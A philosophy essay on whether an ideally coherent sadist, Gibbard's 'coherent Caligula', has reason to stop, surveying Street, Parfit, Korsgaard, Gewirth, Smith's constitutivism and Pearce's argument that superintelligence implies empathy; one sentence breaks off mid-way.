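Hume allows that we call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, as when a man longs for revenge on a thief but has only mislaid his purse, or when someone acts on it by means that won't work. Even in these cases, he says, strictly speaking, the judgment is unreasonable, not the passion.

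Hume thought we can use reason to criticize beliefs and choices of means, and his modern followers usually add inconsistency. On this view, reason gives us no grounds to criticize a consistent set of intrinsic desires. Someone who holds this view can still call a man monstrous for letting the world burn to save his finger. Hume thought we make such judgments by feeling, not by reason alone.

### Caligula without his mistakes

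Allan Gibbard (1999) introduced the coherent Caligula in *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of Christine Korsgaard's lectures on Kantian ethics. He named the character after a Roman emperor notorious for cruelty. Gibbard's Caligula tries to maximize suffering but needn't enjoy it, so he may be a sadist only in the wide sense.

The real Caligula presumably made many mistakes. To get from him to Gibbard's character, we have to remove those mistakes, and after removing each one we can ask what is left to criticize.

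Suppose the sadist at first believes that slaves feel less pain than senators, so he torments only senators. His belief is a factual error, and once he learns the truth, he torments slaves too.

Caligula may also choose his means badly. Perhaps he throws people to lions, which kill them in minutes, when he could make them suffer for years in a mine. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes how the philosopher Sharon Street treats such oversights. If a woman judges that she must get to Rome immediately, and only a plane will get her there in time, then she has a reason to take a plane even if this hasn't occurred to her. By the same reasoning, Caligula has a reason to use the mine even if he hasn't thought of it.

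Next, suppose that Caligula sometimes pities a prisoner and judges that he ought to let him go, which conflicts with his policy. When a person's judgments conflict, Street gives priority to the one that is more deeply the person's own, meaning that it supports and is supported by more of the person's other values. Her example is a woman who thinks she should eat a bowl of chili and also that she should live a long and healthy life. If the chili contains nuts and she is allergic to them, the second judgment takes priority. Caligula's love of suffering is tied to everything else he cares about, while his pity is a passing mood, so by this standard he ought to ignore his pity.

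The result would also be odd if the cruel and kind judgments were equally deep. The paper imagines a diner who judges both that he ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that he ought to have the salad rather than the soup. It argues that, on Street's account, the two judgments cancel out and he has no reason to eat either. Similarly, a tyrant who was evenly torn about a prisoner would apparently have no reason to spare him or to torture him.

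Finally, Caligula might overlook what his own values imply. He would resent anybody who tortured him, so perhaps he ought to object to torture in general. But a chess player can want to win and want his opponent to lose without contradicting himself. Caligula can likewise want others to suffer and want not to suffer himself, provided he never claims that everyone should be free from torture. (Korsgaard thinks that being an agent at all commits him to more than this.)

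Each correction has left the sadist at least as cruel as before. Making a person more consistent changes his stray judgments to fit his deepest ones, so it makes mostly kind people better and mostly cruel people worse.

By now the Humean has nothing left to criticize, but Caligula may still not know every normative fact, meaning every fact about what is good or what anyone has reason to do. *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (Mitchell, 2023) includes knowing all the relevant *non-normative* facts among the requirements of ideal coherence. If it is also a fact that Caligula has a reason to stop, he has missed it. We can't simply stipulate that he knows all the normative facts too, because philosophers disagree about whether there are any.

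### Pain on Tuesdays

Street, a constructivist, thinks an agent has no reasons that are independent of the agent's own values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists hold that no normative truths are independent of what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. In Street's Humean version, what a person has reason to do follows from that person's own values and the non-normative facts. A person can still be badly mistaken about his reasons, but only by the standard of his own values.

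Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends this view against cases of people whose values are perfectly consistent but very strange. The title refers to a man imagined by Parfit who would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. In Parfit's original version, the man minds pain in the usual way when Tuesday comes, and no false belief explains his attitude. If Parfit is right that the man is irrational, a desire can be irrational even when it involves no mistake about facts or means.

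According to Richard Chappell (2009) in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Street replies that we need to imagine the man more fully. She distinguishes two versions of him. In one, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he schedules an agonizing operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he does everything he can to get out of it. He is so divided that it is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, and on Monday he treats that person much as a callous man treats a stranger.

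In the other version, his attitude never changes, and he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. Street imagines that a peculiar evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he becomes as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk who walks calmly over hot coals. He doesn't seem irrational, because he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays.

Chappell calls this second man Indy and objects that he isn't the man Parfit had in mind. If Indy lost track of the days, he might notice that pain had stopped bothering him and conclude that it was Tuesday. So Indy cares about whether pain will make him suffer, as everybody else does, and not about the day of the week.

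To test this, Chappell imagines a machine that can give Indy either the full experience of intense suffering on a Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he doesn't become detached, or moderate suffering on an actual Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and Street hasn't defended anyone who is indifferent to it. If he chooses Tuesday, he is picking the worse suffering because of its date, and he no longer seems reasonable.

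I think most readers will agree with

Street could answer Chappell's point about the machine by saying that we are judging a creature unlike any we have met, and that our intuitions about it are worth little. But then she would have to say that nothing is wrong with choosing agony over a milder pain because of the day it falls on, which is hard to believe.

Even if the man who chooses Tuesday is irrational, Caligula may not be. The man in Parfit's story will suffer the agony he chooses, while Caligula never feels the pain he causes. It is arbitrary to treat one's own pain differently because of the day of the week, but many people think it does matter whether the pain is one's own or somebody else's. Parfit's case challenges the general rule that consistent desires are never irrational, but anyone who thinks Caligula is irrational still has to show what is wrong with his desires in particular.

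### A visitor from another planet

Street accepts that a fully coherent Caligula might have no reason to stop torturing people, and would have reason to continue. She tries to make this easier to accept by pointing out how unlike us he would be. Anyone we met who lived this way would almost certainly be inconsistent, misinformed and self-deceived, so he would probably have reasons to stop. An agent with none of these faults would look "more like an interesting visitor from another planet than a human being" (Street, quoted in Mitchell).

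Mitchell supports her with the example of intelligent spiders in another galaxy. The females are as big as grizzly bears and often kill and eat their mates. Mitchell thinks we might be horrified but wouldn't say that the females were making a moral mistake. Mitchell also cites survey evidence that people think morality binds everyone in their own culture but become much more relativist about very different ways of life, including those of aliens.

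The spiders are a poor substitute for Caligula, because nothing in the example suggests that they want their mates to suffer. Suppose instead that a female kept her mate alive for a year only because she wanted him in agony. It then seems much less odd to say that his agony gave her a reason to stop, even if she had never heard of human morality.

The surveys don't settle this either. *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents* (Barros, 2019) discusses similar studies and notes that a large minority of participants still said one side of a moral disagreement must be wrong, however distant the two cultures were. Even a unanimous survey would show only what people think about Caligula's reasons.

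The two cases also differ once we fill in the details. The Tuesday man stops seeming irrational because, in Street's fuller description of his life, he turns out not to suffer. But Caligula's victims are still in agony however much we learn about him.

### The reason he may have missed

Realists about reasons hold that some facts give us reasons regardless of what we want, a position Parfit defends in *On What Matters* (2011). As Simon Kirchin explains in *Reading Parfit* (2017), Parfit's opponents think that what we have most reason to do depends only on our desires, or on the desires we would have if we were better informed. Parfit asks us to imagine people who want to go through something extremely painful. If they wanted it enough, his opponents would have to say that they had most reason to choose it, which Parfit finds incredible.

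That argument is about a person's own pain. To reach Caligula, a realist needs another step:

1. The nature of agony gives the person who would feel it a reason to prevent it, whatever he wants.
2. If agony gives him this reason because of what it is like, it gives everyone else a reason too.
3. So Caligula has a reason to prevent his victims' agony.

A Humean can resist the first premise by pointing out that people in agony want it to stop, and that their reason to avoid it may come from that desire. The Tuesday man is important to Parfit here because on Monday he has no desire to avoid Tuesday's agony, yet he still seems to have a reason to avoid it.

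The second premise is more doubtful. An egoist could agree that agony gives a reason to the person who feels it but deny that it gives one to anybody else. Thomas Nagel answers in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that pain seems just as dreadful when we ignore whose it is. A man with a crushed hand thinks his pain is bad because of how it feels, not because it is his. Caligula's victims are in the same position, since their pain feels the same way.

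This is a good argument, but Caligula can accept all its claims about how his victims feel. He knows that their pain is dreadful, and that is why he wants it. The realist has to add that the dreadfulness of the pain counts against causing it, for Caligula as well as for his victims. If Caligula asks how the realist knows this, the realist will find it hard to offer any evidence that Caligula doesn't already have.

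Street developed a further objection in an earlier paper (2006). Evolution shaped what we value by favouring whatever helped our ancestors survive and have children. If there were also independent facts about reasons, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our evolved values matched them. Parfit compares such facts to mathematics, where there seem to be truths we can know by thinking, although we can't see or touch what they are about.

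Consistency isn't enough to make beliefs reasonable. Imagine a man who thinks the sun won't rise tomorrow because it always has before. Each time it rises, he takes this as more evidence that it won't rise the next day. He could follow this rule for the rest of his life without contradicting himself, and he would still be irrational. A realist can say that Caligula, too, is consistent but irrational. The Humean will reply that the man's predictions keep turning out false, whereas nothing that happens could prove Caligula's aim wrong.

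Many people find it impossible to accept that Caligula has no reason to stop, and realists may take this as support for their view. Julia Driver's chapter in Kirchin's collection suggests another explanation. She discusses a story in which Craig kills Jack and Jill because their argument is blocking the traffic. Readers accept stories about talking mice, but they balk when the narrator adds that Craig did the right thing. One explanation is that killing for such a reason couldn't possibly be right. Driver instead proposes that we are unwilling to go against our deep moral commitments, even in imagination. If she is right, our resistance to the claim about Caligula may only show how much we care about his victims.

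### Criticizing Caligula without realism

Some constructivists want to keep the idea that reasons depend on what agents value, and still find something to say against Caligula.

One approach is to make the verdict relative to a standard. In the simplest version, "wrong" works like the word "today". Someone who says "today is sunny" doesn't disagree with someone who says a year later "today isn't sunny", because they are talking about different days. Similarly, "torture is wrong" might mean that torture is wrong by the speaker's own standards. One objection is that we and Caligula then don't disagree about torture either. Barros reports a second objection, from Paul Boghossian, that this view turns a condemnation of torture into a mere description of somebody's standards.

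Barros prefers a view on which we really do disagree with Caligula, because we assert exactly what he denies, but the truth of each claim depends on the speaker's own standards. Caligula therefore speaks truly when he says he ought to torture people. Karl Schafer prefers a view on which truth depends on the standards of whoever is assessing the claim, so we can call what Caligula says false. But Caligula can call what we say false on the same basis, so this view doesn't identify a mistake that he could discover.

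Barros thinks we can oppose Caligula without showing that he is irrational. On this view, our reasons depend on our values, so if we value other people's lives, we have every reason to stop him, even though he has every reason to continue. We can also blame him publicly to show our neighbours what we stand for, rather than to persuade him. And we can stop arguing with him and treat him as a danger to be contained.

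All this explains why we would lock Caligula up, but it explains less well why we condemn people we can't affect. Barros predicts that someone's behaviour will bother us less the further it is from our sphere of influence, because it interferes less with what we value. But if I value people not being tortured, wherever they are, then torture on a distant planet is as contrary to my values as torture next door.

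The other approach, which Driver takes, is to require coherence between people as well as within each person. She argues that our reasons depend on the point of view of social creatures, not on each person's peculiarities. She starts from Hume's observation that people who judged everything from their own position could hardly talk to each other. To discuss people's characters, they have to correct for their own position and use a common standard. On this view, a person can have a reason to help others even if he has no desire to.

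If Caligula is a social creature, he may then have a reason to stop. But he could learn to use the common standard fluently without letting it guide him. Hume admits that our feelings don't always follow the standard. Driver accepts that these reasons depend on facts about human nature, so a Caligula who was never social might not have them. Carla Bagnoli, who prefers a Kantian account, objects that Humean constructivists of this kind recognize that some ethical judgments are meant to apply to everyone, but can't fully justify applying them to everyone.

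Mitchell tentatively suggests a different restriction, which is to count only the values a person holds during "peak experiences", brief moments of great joy and apparent insight. For example, a climber watching the sunrise on Kilimanjaro might suddenly feel love for every conscious creature. A Caligula who had such a moment might have reasons to be kind. But he might never have one, or his moment of greatest joy might come while he watches a city burn. We could refuse to call that a peak experience because it contains no love, but then we would be building concern for others into the definition.

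Dale Dorsey proposes a "minimal core" for constructivism, and Schafer expects rational agents to converge. Barros sees both as attempts to avoid putting Caligula on a par with the rest of us. A difficulty for such proposals is that Caligula is already coherent if "coherent" means only that a person's values don't conflict, and if it means more, he can ask why he should care about being coherent in that sense.

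### Two meanings of "irrational"

Street and Parfit disagree about whether Caligula is making a mistake, but they could agree about everything he will do. Both can accept that he could exist, and both can expect him to plan well, learn from experience and remain unmoved when his victims beg.

Part of this disagreement is about what "irrational" means. A Humean calls someone irrational only if he goes wrong by his own standards, for instance by choosing means that defeat his ends, and Caligula doesn't do that. Many realists also call someone irrational if he fails to respond to a sufficiently clear and strong reason, even one he doesn't recognize. Caligula may well be irrational in this sense. But realists don't have to use the word so broadly. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), mostly reserves it for people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgments. He could agree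 with Street that Caligula isn't irrational and still think Caligula has an excellent reason to stop.

Street and Parfit still disagree if we avoid the word "irrational" and ask only whether Caligula has a reason to stop. Parfit thinks this disagreement can disappear too if we aren't careful about what "reason" means. As Kirchin explains, some philosophers may use "he has most reason to do it" to mean just that doing it would best fulfil his informed desires. No realist would deny that Caligula has most reason to torture people in that sense. But Street is making a claim about what really counts in favour of what he does. She thinks nothing counts against it except by the standard of somebody's values, while Parfit thinks his victims' agony counts against it whatever anyone values.

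If Parfit is right, Caligula doesn't know that his victims' agony gives him a reason to stop. Telling him wouldn't necessarily change his behaviour, because on Parfit's view a person can have a reason without any desire to act on it. Caligula might come to believe that he ought to stop and carry on anyway. He would then be acting against his own judgment, and even a Humean could call him inconsistent. He stays coherent only if he keeps believing that the agony gives him no reason to stop.

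## Whether agency itself requires concern for others

Constitutivists think that every agent, even a coherent Caligula, is subject to certain norms or has certain desires because it is an agent. Some constitutivists argue that these include concern for other agents. If they are right, Caligula has a commitment that conflicts with his cruelty, whatever else he wants.

In *Moral Objectivity, Convergence, and Desires*, Dalsotto (2018) compares agency to football. Someone who never tries to score more goals than the other side isn't really playing competitive football, so players can be criticized for not trying. People can avoid this criticism by not playing, but they can't avoid being agents as long as they do anything at all.

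Smith (2013) explains in *A constitutivist theory of reasons* that, if Hume is right, a man who knowingly tortures a baby for fun, and cares about nothing else, may not be open to rational criticism. Constitutivists hope to criticize him by a standard that comes from his own agency.

### "How would you like it?"

Christine Korsgaard's version appears in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the lectures that Gibbard was discussing when he introduced Caligula. Her argument goes roughly like this:

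1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
2. They find reasons in how they think of themselves, for instance as a parent, a teacher or a friend.
3. They need to think of themselves in some such way because they are reflective beings who can't act without reasons. Korsgaard calls this their humanity.
4. So anyone who values anything must value his own humanity.
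5. Reasons are public, so people can share them.
6. So anyone who values his own humanity must value everyone else's.

A sadist could reject the fourth step. He might say that he values other people's pain but has never thought that its value came from his own capacity for reflection. If he instead accepts that he must value his own humanity, he could still say, "My suffering matters to me, and yours doesn't." The argument then depends on the fifth step.

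Korsgaard supports it by drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language only one person could understand. She thinks reasons can't be private either. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. Korsgaard says you can carry on, but not just as you did before. She thinks that hearing the stranger's words as words, and not as noise, already gives the stranger's reasons some hold on you.

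The sadist can agree that reasons are public in the sense that anyone can understand them. He knows the stranger has an excellent reason to want the pain to stop. If he heard her pleas as noise, he would miss much of what he enjoys. If she asks how he would like it, he can honestly answer that he would hate it and would have every reason to fight back, as she does now. He denies only that her reason is also a reason for him. A poker player can understand why her opponent wants her to fold without having any reason to fold herself.

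Korsgaard needs reasons to be public in a stronger sense, so that I can't recognize your reason without it also being a reason for me. Wittgenstein's argument is about what makes words meaningful, and it doesn't seem to show that reasons are public in this sense.

### The right that every agent must claim

Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) starts from what agents need:

1. An agent acts for purposes that he thinks are worth pursuing.
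2. He can't pursue any purposes without freedom and a basic level of well-being, so he must regard these as necessary goods.
3. So he must claim a right to them, which means holding that other people ought not to take them away.
4. He can claim this right only on the ground that he is an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent can say the same, so he must grant all of them the same right.

An emperor might object to the fourth step by saying that he has a right to freedom and well-being because he is emperor. Gewirth has a good answer. If the emperor lost his throne, he would still need freedom and well-being to do anything, and would still have to claim a right to them. His claim therefore can't rest on being emperor.

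The sadist does better to reject the third step, because needing something is different from having a right to it. Gewirth replies that if the sadist won't say that others ought to leave him alone, he has to accept that they may interfere with him, and he can't accept this if he regards his freedom as necessary. But Bernard Williams pointed out in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an agent doesn't have to make any rule for other people, so he can decline to forbid interference without permitting it.

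Suppose two shipwrecked sailors find a plank that will hold only one of them. Each needs it to survive and can see that the other has just as much reason to grab it. Neither contradicts himself by holding on. The sadist can think of his freedom in the same way, as something he needs and will fight for, without supposing that anyone wrongs him by trying to take it.

Even if Gewirth's argument worked, it would limit only the sadist's actions toward other people, not his desires. He could respect everyone's rights and still hope that an earthquake makes them suffer. Michael Smith's argument is about desires, so it bears more directly on whether an ideal agent could be malevolent.

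### Why Smith started again

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that people who reasoned well enough would all end up with the same basic desires about moral matters. He needed this to hold for every possible ideal reasoner, including one who began as a sadist, because agreement among the people who happen to exist could be an accident. Even if everybody alive wanted only pleasure, for example, there could have been people who wanted something else.

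David Enoch found this incredible. As Dalsotto reports, Enoch asks us to imagine that people each pick a random number between 0 and 1, and all pick the same one. Some quirk of human psychology that draws people to a number like 0.5 or 0.7 might explain this, but it wouldn't explain why every possible person picked that number, including those whose minds worked quite differently.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith says his old argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each examines the other's premises and finds what seem to him good reasons to reject them. One ends up with utilitarian desires, and the other wants people to follow contractualist principles. Smith could not say which of them had reasoned badly without already knowing what is worth wanting, which the convergence of good reasoners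 was supposed to establish.

### What makes an agent a good one

Smith now starts from Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea of a "goodness-fixing kind", a kind that sets the standard for how good its members are. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good parasite feeds well off its host, even if we think parasites are bad.

Smith thinks that "agent" is a kind like this. Agents act on their beliefs to get what they want, so a good agent is good at finding out what the world is like and at satisfying its desires. An ideal agent has these abilities to the highest degree, and would still have and use them if circumstances were somewhat different. Similarly, a car that starts only on warm days is a worse car than one that always starts, even on a warm day when both would start.

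None of this mentions kindness. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, tries to derive it as follows:

1. An ideal agent robustly has and uses his abilities at every moment of his life.
2. What he can do later depends on what he wants now. If he merely happens not to want to deceive or obstruct his later self, his later success is fragile.
3. So, as part of being ideal, he must want to have these abilities in future and want not to interfere with his use of them.
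4. His abilities also depend on other agents, who could deceive him, obstruct him or fail to help him. If they merely happen not to want to do him harm, his success is again fragile.
5. So he must live among agents who, because they too are ideal, want every agent to have these abilities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
6. So every ideal agent has these two desires.

To illustrate the second step, suppose a man of forty wants to believe, when he is seventy, that his marriage was happy, whether or not it was. He burns his diaries and forges affectionate letters. He may get what he wants, but he makes his later self less able to know the truth. A strong desire not to interfere with his later self's judgment would have stopped him.

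The last two steps get from what I need from other people to what I must be like myself by applying the same standard to everyone. If your concern for me is to be more than luck, it has to come from your being an ideal agent. In that case, I can't be an ideal agent unless I'm also concerned about you.

Smith calls the two desires "to help" and "not to interfere". The second applies only to people whose aims don't require them to interfere with others, so an ideal agent could stop a torturer.

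Smith also thinks that what anyone has reason to do depends on what an ideal version of them would want them to do. Caligula's ideal version would want him to help people and not interfere with them, so Caligula has a reason to do both, although he doesn't want to. The same would be true of Street's visitor from another planet, because Smith's argument is meant to cover every possible agent who can reflect.

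Smith claims that the Humean view contradicts itself because it implies that ideal agents can have any intrinsic desires, but ideal agents also have to be robust, which requires particular desires. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* argues more modestly that the Humean account of an ideal agent and Smith's are equally economical, but that agents of Smith's kind do what they have reason to do more robustly. Smith admits that this doesn't prove that his account is the best, and leaves that argument "for another day".

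A Humean can avoid the contradiction by denying that ideal agents have to be robust in this way. Humeans imagine a better-informed and more consistent version of a person to correct his mistakes, and fragility isn't a mistake. Smith finds it paradoxical that an agent could lack the desires he needs to act robustly on his reasons and still not be open to criticism. But a man without bodyguards also lacks something that would make his success more robust, and we don't call him irrational for that. Smith could reply that bodyguards aren't part of a person's mind, but the ideal neighbours that Smith's ideal agent needs aren't part of his mind either.

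The sadist also has his own reason to refuse these desires. If he came to care strongly about everyone's abilities, he might be safer, but he would cause much less suffering, which would be very bad given what he wants now.

### Missiles and headaches

In *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, Bukoski (2016) makes several objections to Smith's earlier statements of the argument. In *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, Lindeman sets out and replies to these objections, though she isn't convinced that Smith's project succeeds.

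One objection is to what Bukoski calls the robustness thesis, the claim that an ideal agent has what it takes to remain ideal, as far as this is under his control. Good things of other kinds don't always preserve themselves; a good missile, for example, destroys itself when it reaches its target. Bukoski suspects that Smith insists on self-preservation for agents only because it helps him derive a morality.

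Lindeman replies that even a missile's guidance system has to last until it has done its job. The job of an agent is to realize intrinsic desires, and she thinks this job never ends. People who want to look after their families or stay healthy never finish doing so. An agent's abilities must therefore last indefinitely.

This reply works for a sadist who wants as much suffering as possible, since he always has more to do. It works less well for someone whose only intrinsic desire is that everyone else be dead. Once they are, he no longer needs his abilities, just as the missile no longer needs its guidance system once it has hit its target. Lindeman could say that agency in general has no end point, even if this agent's aim does. But she supports her claim with examples of what people usually want, and his desire isn't like those.

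Bukoski also objects to what he calls the symmetry thesis, the claim that an agent's relationship to other people isn't relevantly different from his relationship to his own future self. Dalsotto illustrates concern for one's future self with a man who knows he will have a crippling headache but won't take a pill that would prevent it, because he dislikes medicine. According to Smith's argument, the man isn't an ideal agent, because he is letting his future self lose the ability to think and act well. In his 2013 paper, Smith said that there is no deep difference between a person's relation to his own later beliefs and desires and his relation to other people's. On this view, if he ought to care about his own headache next week, he ought to care about other people's headaches too.

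Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, explains that Smith thinks it arbitrary to treat like cases differently. But a sadist who says that only his own suffering matters can point to a difference between his future self and his victims that matters to him. His future self will carry on his projects, while his victims will try to stop them. He may also care about his future self just because it is himself, as most people do.

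Lindeman thinks Smith doesn't need the general symmetry thesis, only two particular similarities between other people and an agent's own past and future selves. First, an agent can't directly use the abilities of its future self or of other people, though it can affect both. Second, an agent depends on other people as well as on its past self for the abilities it has. So an agent also damages itself when it damages someone whose help it later needs.

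That seems a better argument, because it doesn't assume that other people matter as much as I do. But it only gives the sadist a reason to look after people he might need. Lindeman answers that the sadist might need anybody. An ideal agent must be ready for every possibility, however unlikely, and can't foresee which will come about, so he has to care about everyone's abilities.

### A sadist with nobody to fear

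The argument from dependence is weakest against a sadist who has no rivals. Smith considers an agent who might be safe without anyone's goodwill, either because he is powerful enough to dominate everybody or because he lives where nobody can reach him. Smith thinks such an agent is still fragile, because others could interfere with him if he were a little weaker or less isolated.

Suppose a tyrant lives on an island with a thousand captives and has all the weapons and food. A lock might break one night and let a captive reach the armoury, so Smith is right that the tyrant would be safer if the captives wished him well. But that requires goodwill from them, not from him. He could even try to produce their goodwill by raising captives from birth to love him and care nothing for one another. It wouldn't then be an accident, and he still wouldn't have to wish anybody well.

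Smith could reply that this upbringing might fail. That is true, but his ideal agents have a similar problem. If we put one of them on an island with a thousand ruthless people, he might not last a week. Smith avoids this by making it part of the account that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. When one of these neighbours is tempted to do harm, he controls himself. (Smith's example of self-control is a person who pinches himself whenever he is about to act against his own judgment, and the pain brings him back into line.)

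Smith might say that a robust agent needs to cope only with situations close to the ideal one, in which his neighbours are slightly worse than ideal. But the tyrant can likewise say that he needs to cope only with being slightly weaker, which makes no difference if he is strong enough. Suppose a member of the ideal community would lose control and kill a neighbour in one out of a hundred situations like theirs, while the tyrant would lose his island in only one out of a thousand situations like his. Then the tyrant is more robust than an agent in the ideal community, at least as far as other people are concerned.

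Suppose a sadist lives on a remote planet with a few captives who are too weak to threaten him, and no one else can reach him. Smith points out that agents owe their abilities partly to other people's help, and somebody presumably fed and taught this sadist when he was a child. But he has already received that help, and wishing his captives well now won't make it more secure.

Lindeman answers that the sadist might still need one of his captives some day. If he falls ill, perhaps only the woman he has blinded could have recognized the symptoms. But if he treats his captives well and lets them grow strong, one of them might kill him. Lindeman acknowledges this problem in a note, saying that Smith has to explain why helping a future enemy doesn't count as undermining oneself. The problem is serious for the sadist. If there is one chance in a million that he will ever need a particular captive,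 and one chance in ten that she would kill him if she were free and healthy, then concern for his own future gives him more reason to keep her chained up than to free her.

### Why be a good agent?

Even if ideal agents care about everyone, a sadist may ask why he should want to be one. Bukoski's normativity objection raises a version of this question. Lindeman explains that the objection depends on a distinction between two meanings of "ideal". An agent can be ideal by being an excellent example of an agent or by being fully rational. Smith's recent argument is about excellent examples of agents, but on his account of reasons, we should do what a fully rational version of ourselves would want. So he needs to show that a fully rational agent would have the desires that an excellent one has.

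Lindeman tries to connect agency to concern for others, starting from the claim that a fully rational agent must not owe his true beliefs about what is desirable to luck. If he had no desire to protect his own judgment, he might damage it in pursuit of something else, and only luck would keep his beliefs true. This is a good reason for him to protect his own judgment. But a sadist can keep his own judgment sound while he destroys a prisoner's, so Lindeman still needs the argument that a rational agent depends on other people.

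David Enoch made a more general objection in 2006. *New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler, 2019) presents it using a game called "shmess", which is like chess but has slightly different rules. If you tell me I have broken a rule of chess, I can say I am playing shmess, and you would have to give me a reason to play chess instead. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever feature is supposed to commit agents to morality. If the sadist can be a shmagent, he needs a reason to be an agent instead, and the nature of agency can't provide it.

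Luca Ferrero replies that we can't opt out of agency the way we can quit a game. People who decide to play shmess are still acting, and so are people who ask whether they should be agents. So the sadist can't ask for a reason to be an agent without already being one. Enoch answers that this doesn't help, because being unable to avoid doing something doesn't mean we ought to do it.

In a different reply to Ferrero, Evan Tiffany agrees that we can't escape agency in a minimal sense, such as being able to act for reasons. But he thinks this is too little to support strong norms, and that we can escape the richer kinds of agency from which constitutivists derive those norms. Leffler thinks that Tiffany begs the question by assuming that there is more than one relevant kind of agency. But Leffler also argues that a shmagent could be sophisticated enough to have reasons of its own without being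 an agent as constitutivists define it.

Tiffany's worry seems to apply to Smith. A sadist must be an agent in the ordinary sense to do anything, but he can do a great deal without being an ideal agent, as Smith thinks ordinary people do every day. So the sadist doesn't have to claim that he is a shmagent. He can admit that he is an agent, and even a poor one by the standard of the kind, and ask why that should bother him. A burglar who leaves a note of apology with his address on it is a bad burglar, but he may not have made a mistake. He can stop being a burglar, but the point also holds for kinds that nobody can leave. A celibate priest can't stop being a living organism, and he needn't be sorry that he is biologically an unsuccessful one.

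Lindeman thinks Smith doesn't have to make anyone care about being a good agent. Smith only has to show that everyone has certain reasons, and he has a separate account of reasons to do that. This seems right, but the disagreement is then about that account. Caligula has a reason to stop only if reasons depend on what an ideal agent of Smith's kind would want, and a Humean will deny that they do.

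### What Smith's conclusion would rule out

If Smith is right, an agent who doesn't care about other people's abilities is open to criticism and falls short of the ideal, but he can still exist and be very capable. Smith ranks agents by how well and how robustly they do what they have reason to do, and says that those below the top may know less, plan less well, or owe their success partly to luck. A tormentor could know more than any human ever has, plan brilliantly, and fall short of the ideal only because he doesn't care about anyone else. The argument gives no reason to think such an agent would fail in practice.

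It also doesn't follow that he would change if he became more intelligent. Smith says someone who lacks the right desires can use self-control to do what he believes he has most reason to do. But the sadist believes he has most reason to torture people, so self-control would only make him more persistent. For self-control to change him, he would first have to accept Smith's argument, and he could be very intelligent and still reject it, as many philosophers do.

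The conclusion may not rule out malevolence even in an ideal agent. Smith requires ideal agents to have two "suitably strong" desires and leaves the rest up to them. Suppose that a woman with both desires also has a weak intrinsic desire that her neighbour be miserable. The other two always outweigh it, so she never acts on it and helps him whenever he needs help. Smith also requires an ideal agent's desires to be coherent and unified, and he might say that hers aren't. But people often want things that conflict, such as a quiet life and an exciting one, and perhaps an ideal agent could too.

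Her desires may not conflict. According to Smith, causing pain counts as interference when it affects a person's ability to know the world and get what he wants in it. Extreme agony can do this by leaving someone unable to act. A very faint pain doesn't, and there is no sharp line between the two. So the woman could want her neighbour to have a dull toothache that never stops him from doing anything, and could even cause it, without going against either desire that Smith requires. If the neighbour wants to be free of the toothache, causing it would frustrate that desire, and Smith might count this as interference. But she could still hope that his tooth ached without causing it.

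Smith's argument is stronger against the wish that others die than against the wish that they suffer, because death destroys all of a person's abilities. An ideal agent who wanted every agent to have these abilities would have a standing desire that no agent die.

Smith's two principles also protect only agents. He counts infants and many animals as agents because they have desires and can act on them. But a dying man might still feel pain when he can no longer think, want anything or act. If his abilities can't be restored, hurting him doesn't interfere with them, and nobody can help him keep them. As Davis notes, the moral reasons in Smith's account concern people's rational capacities, not their well-being. Smith allows other considerations, such as dignity, to help settle what his principles require, and these might protect the dying man. But the argument from agency alone gives a sadist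 no reason to spare him. To object to the sadist's desire in this case, we would have to appeal to the pain itself.

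## Whether understanding suffering removes the desire for it

Respect for agency may not protect a dying man from a sadist, but an understanding of his pain might. Some philosophers think that anyone who really knew what the man was going through would want it to stop. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suffering is bad, and its badness is part of what it is like.
2. A sufficiently intelligent being would know what suffering is like.
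3. Whoever knows what suffering is like wants to prevent it.
4. So anyone who wants others to suffer is ignorant of what suffering is like, and no sufficiently intelligent being wants it.

The argument doesn't work as well for death. The dead experience nothing, so a killer can't learn what is bad about being dead by sharing the experience. He could learn how much his victims want to live, but he may know that already.

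### Pearce's superintelligence

David Pearce, a philosopher who hopes that biotechnology will abolish suffering, gives the most ambitious version of this argument. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) considers the objection that some sociopaths do well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care. He replies that they don't know it well enough. IQ tests measure skill with words, numbers and patterns, but not how well a person represents what somebody else's experience is like. His talk *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016) treats such experiences as part of nature, like the mass of an electron, so a mind that can't grasp them has missed something real.

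Pearce draws on mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people who see somebody else being touched or hurt feel it themselves. He imagines a "full-spectrum superintelligence" with a much more general form of this ability, which would understand your feelings better than you do. He says it couldn't wantonly hurt you, because it would feel your pain as its own. By this standard, the rest of us are perhaps "quasi-sociopaths", since evolution has favoured creatures that treat their own lives as the centre of the world.

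Pearce claims less than he seems to. He accepts that an unfeeling machine could turn the world's matter into "dolorium", a substance made for suffering, without understanding what it was doing. He denies only that such a machine would have full-spectrum intelligence. He also says that intelligence includes understanding what matters. If suffering matters, and understanding this includes caring about it, then his definition of intelligence rules out a malevolent superintelligence.

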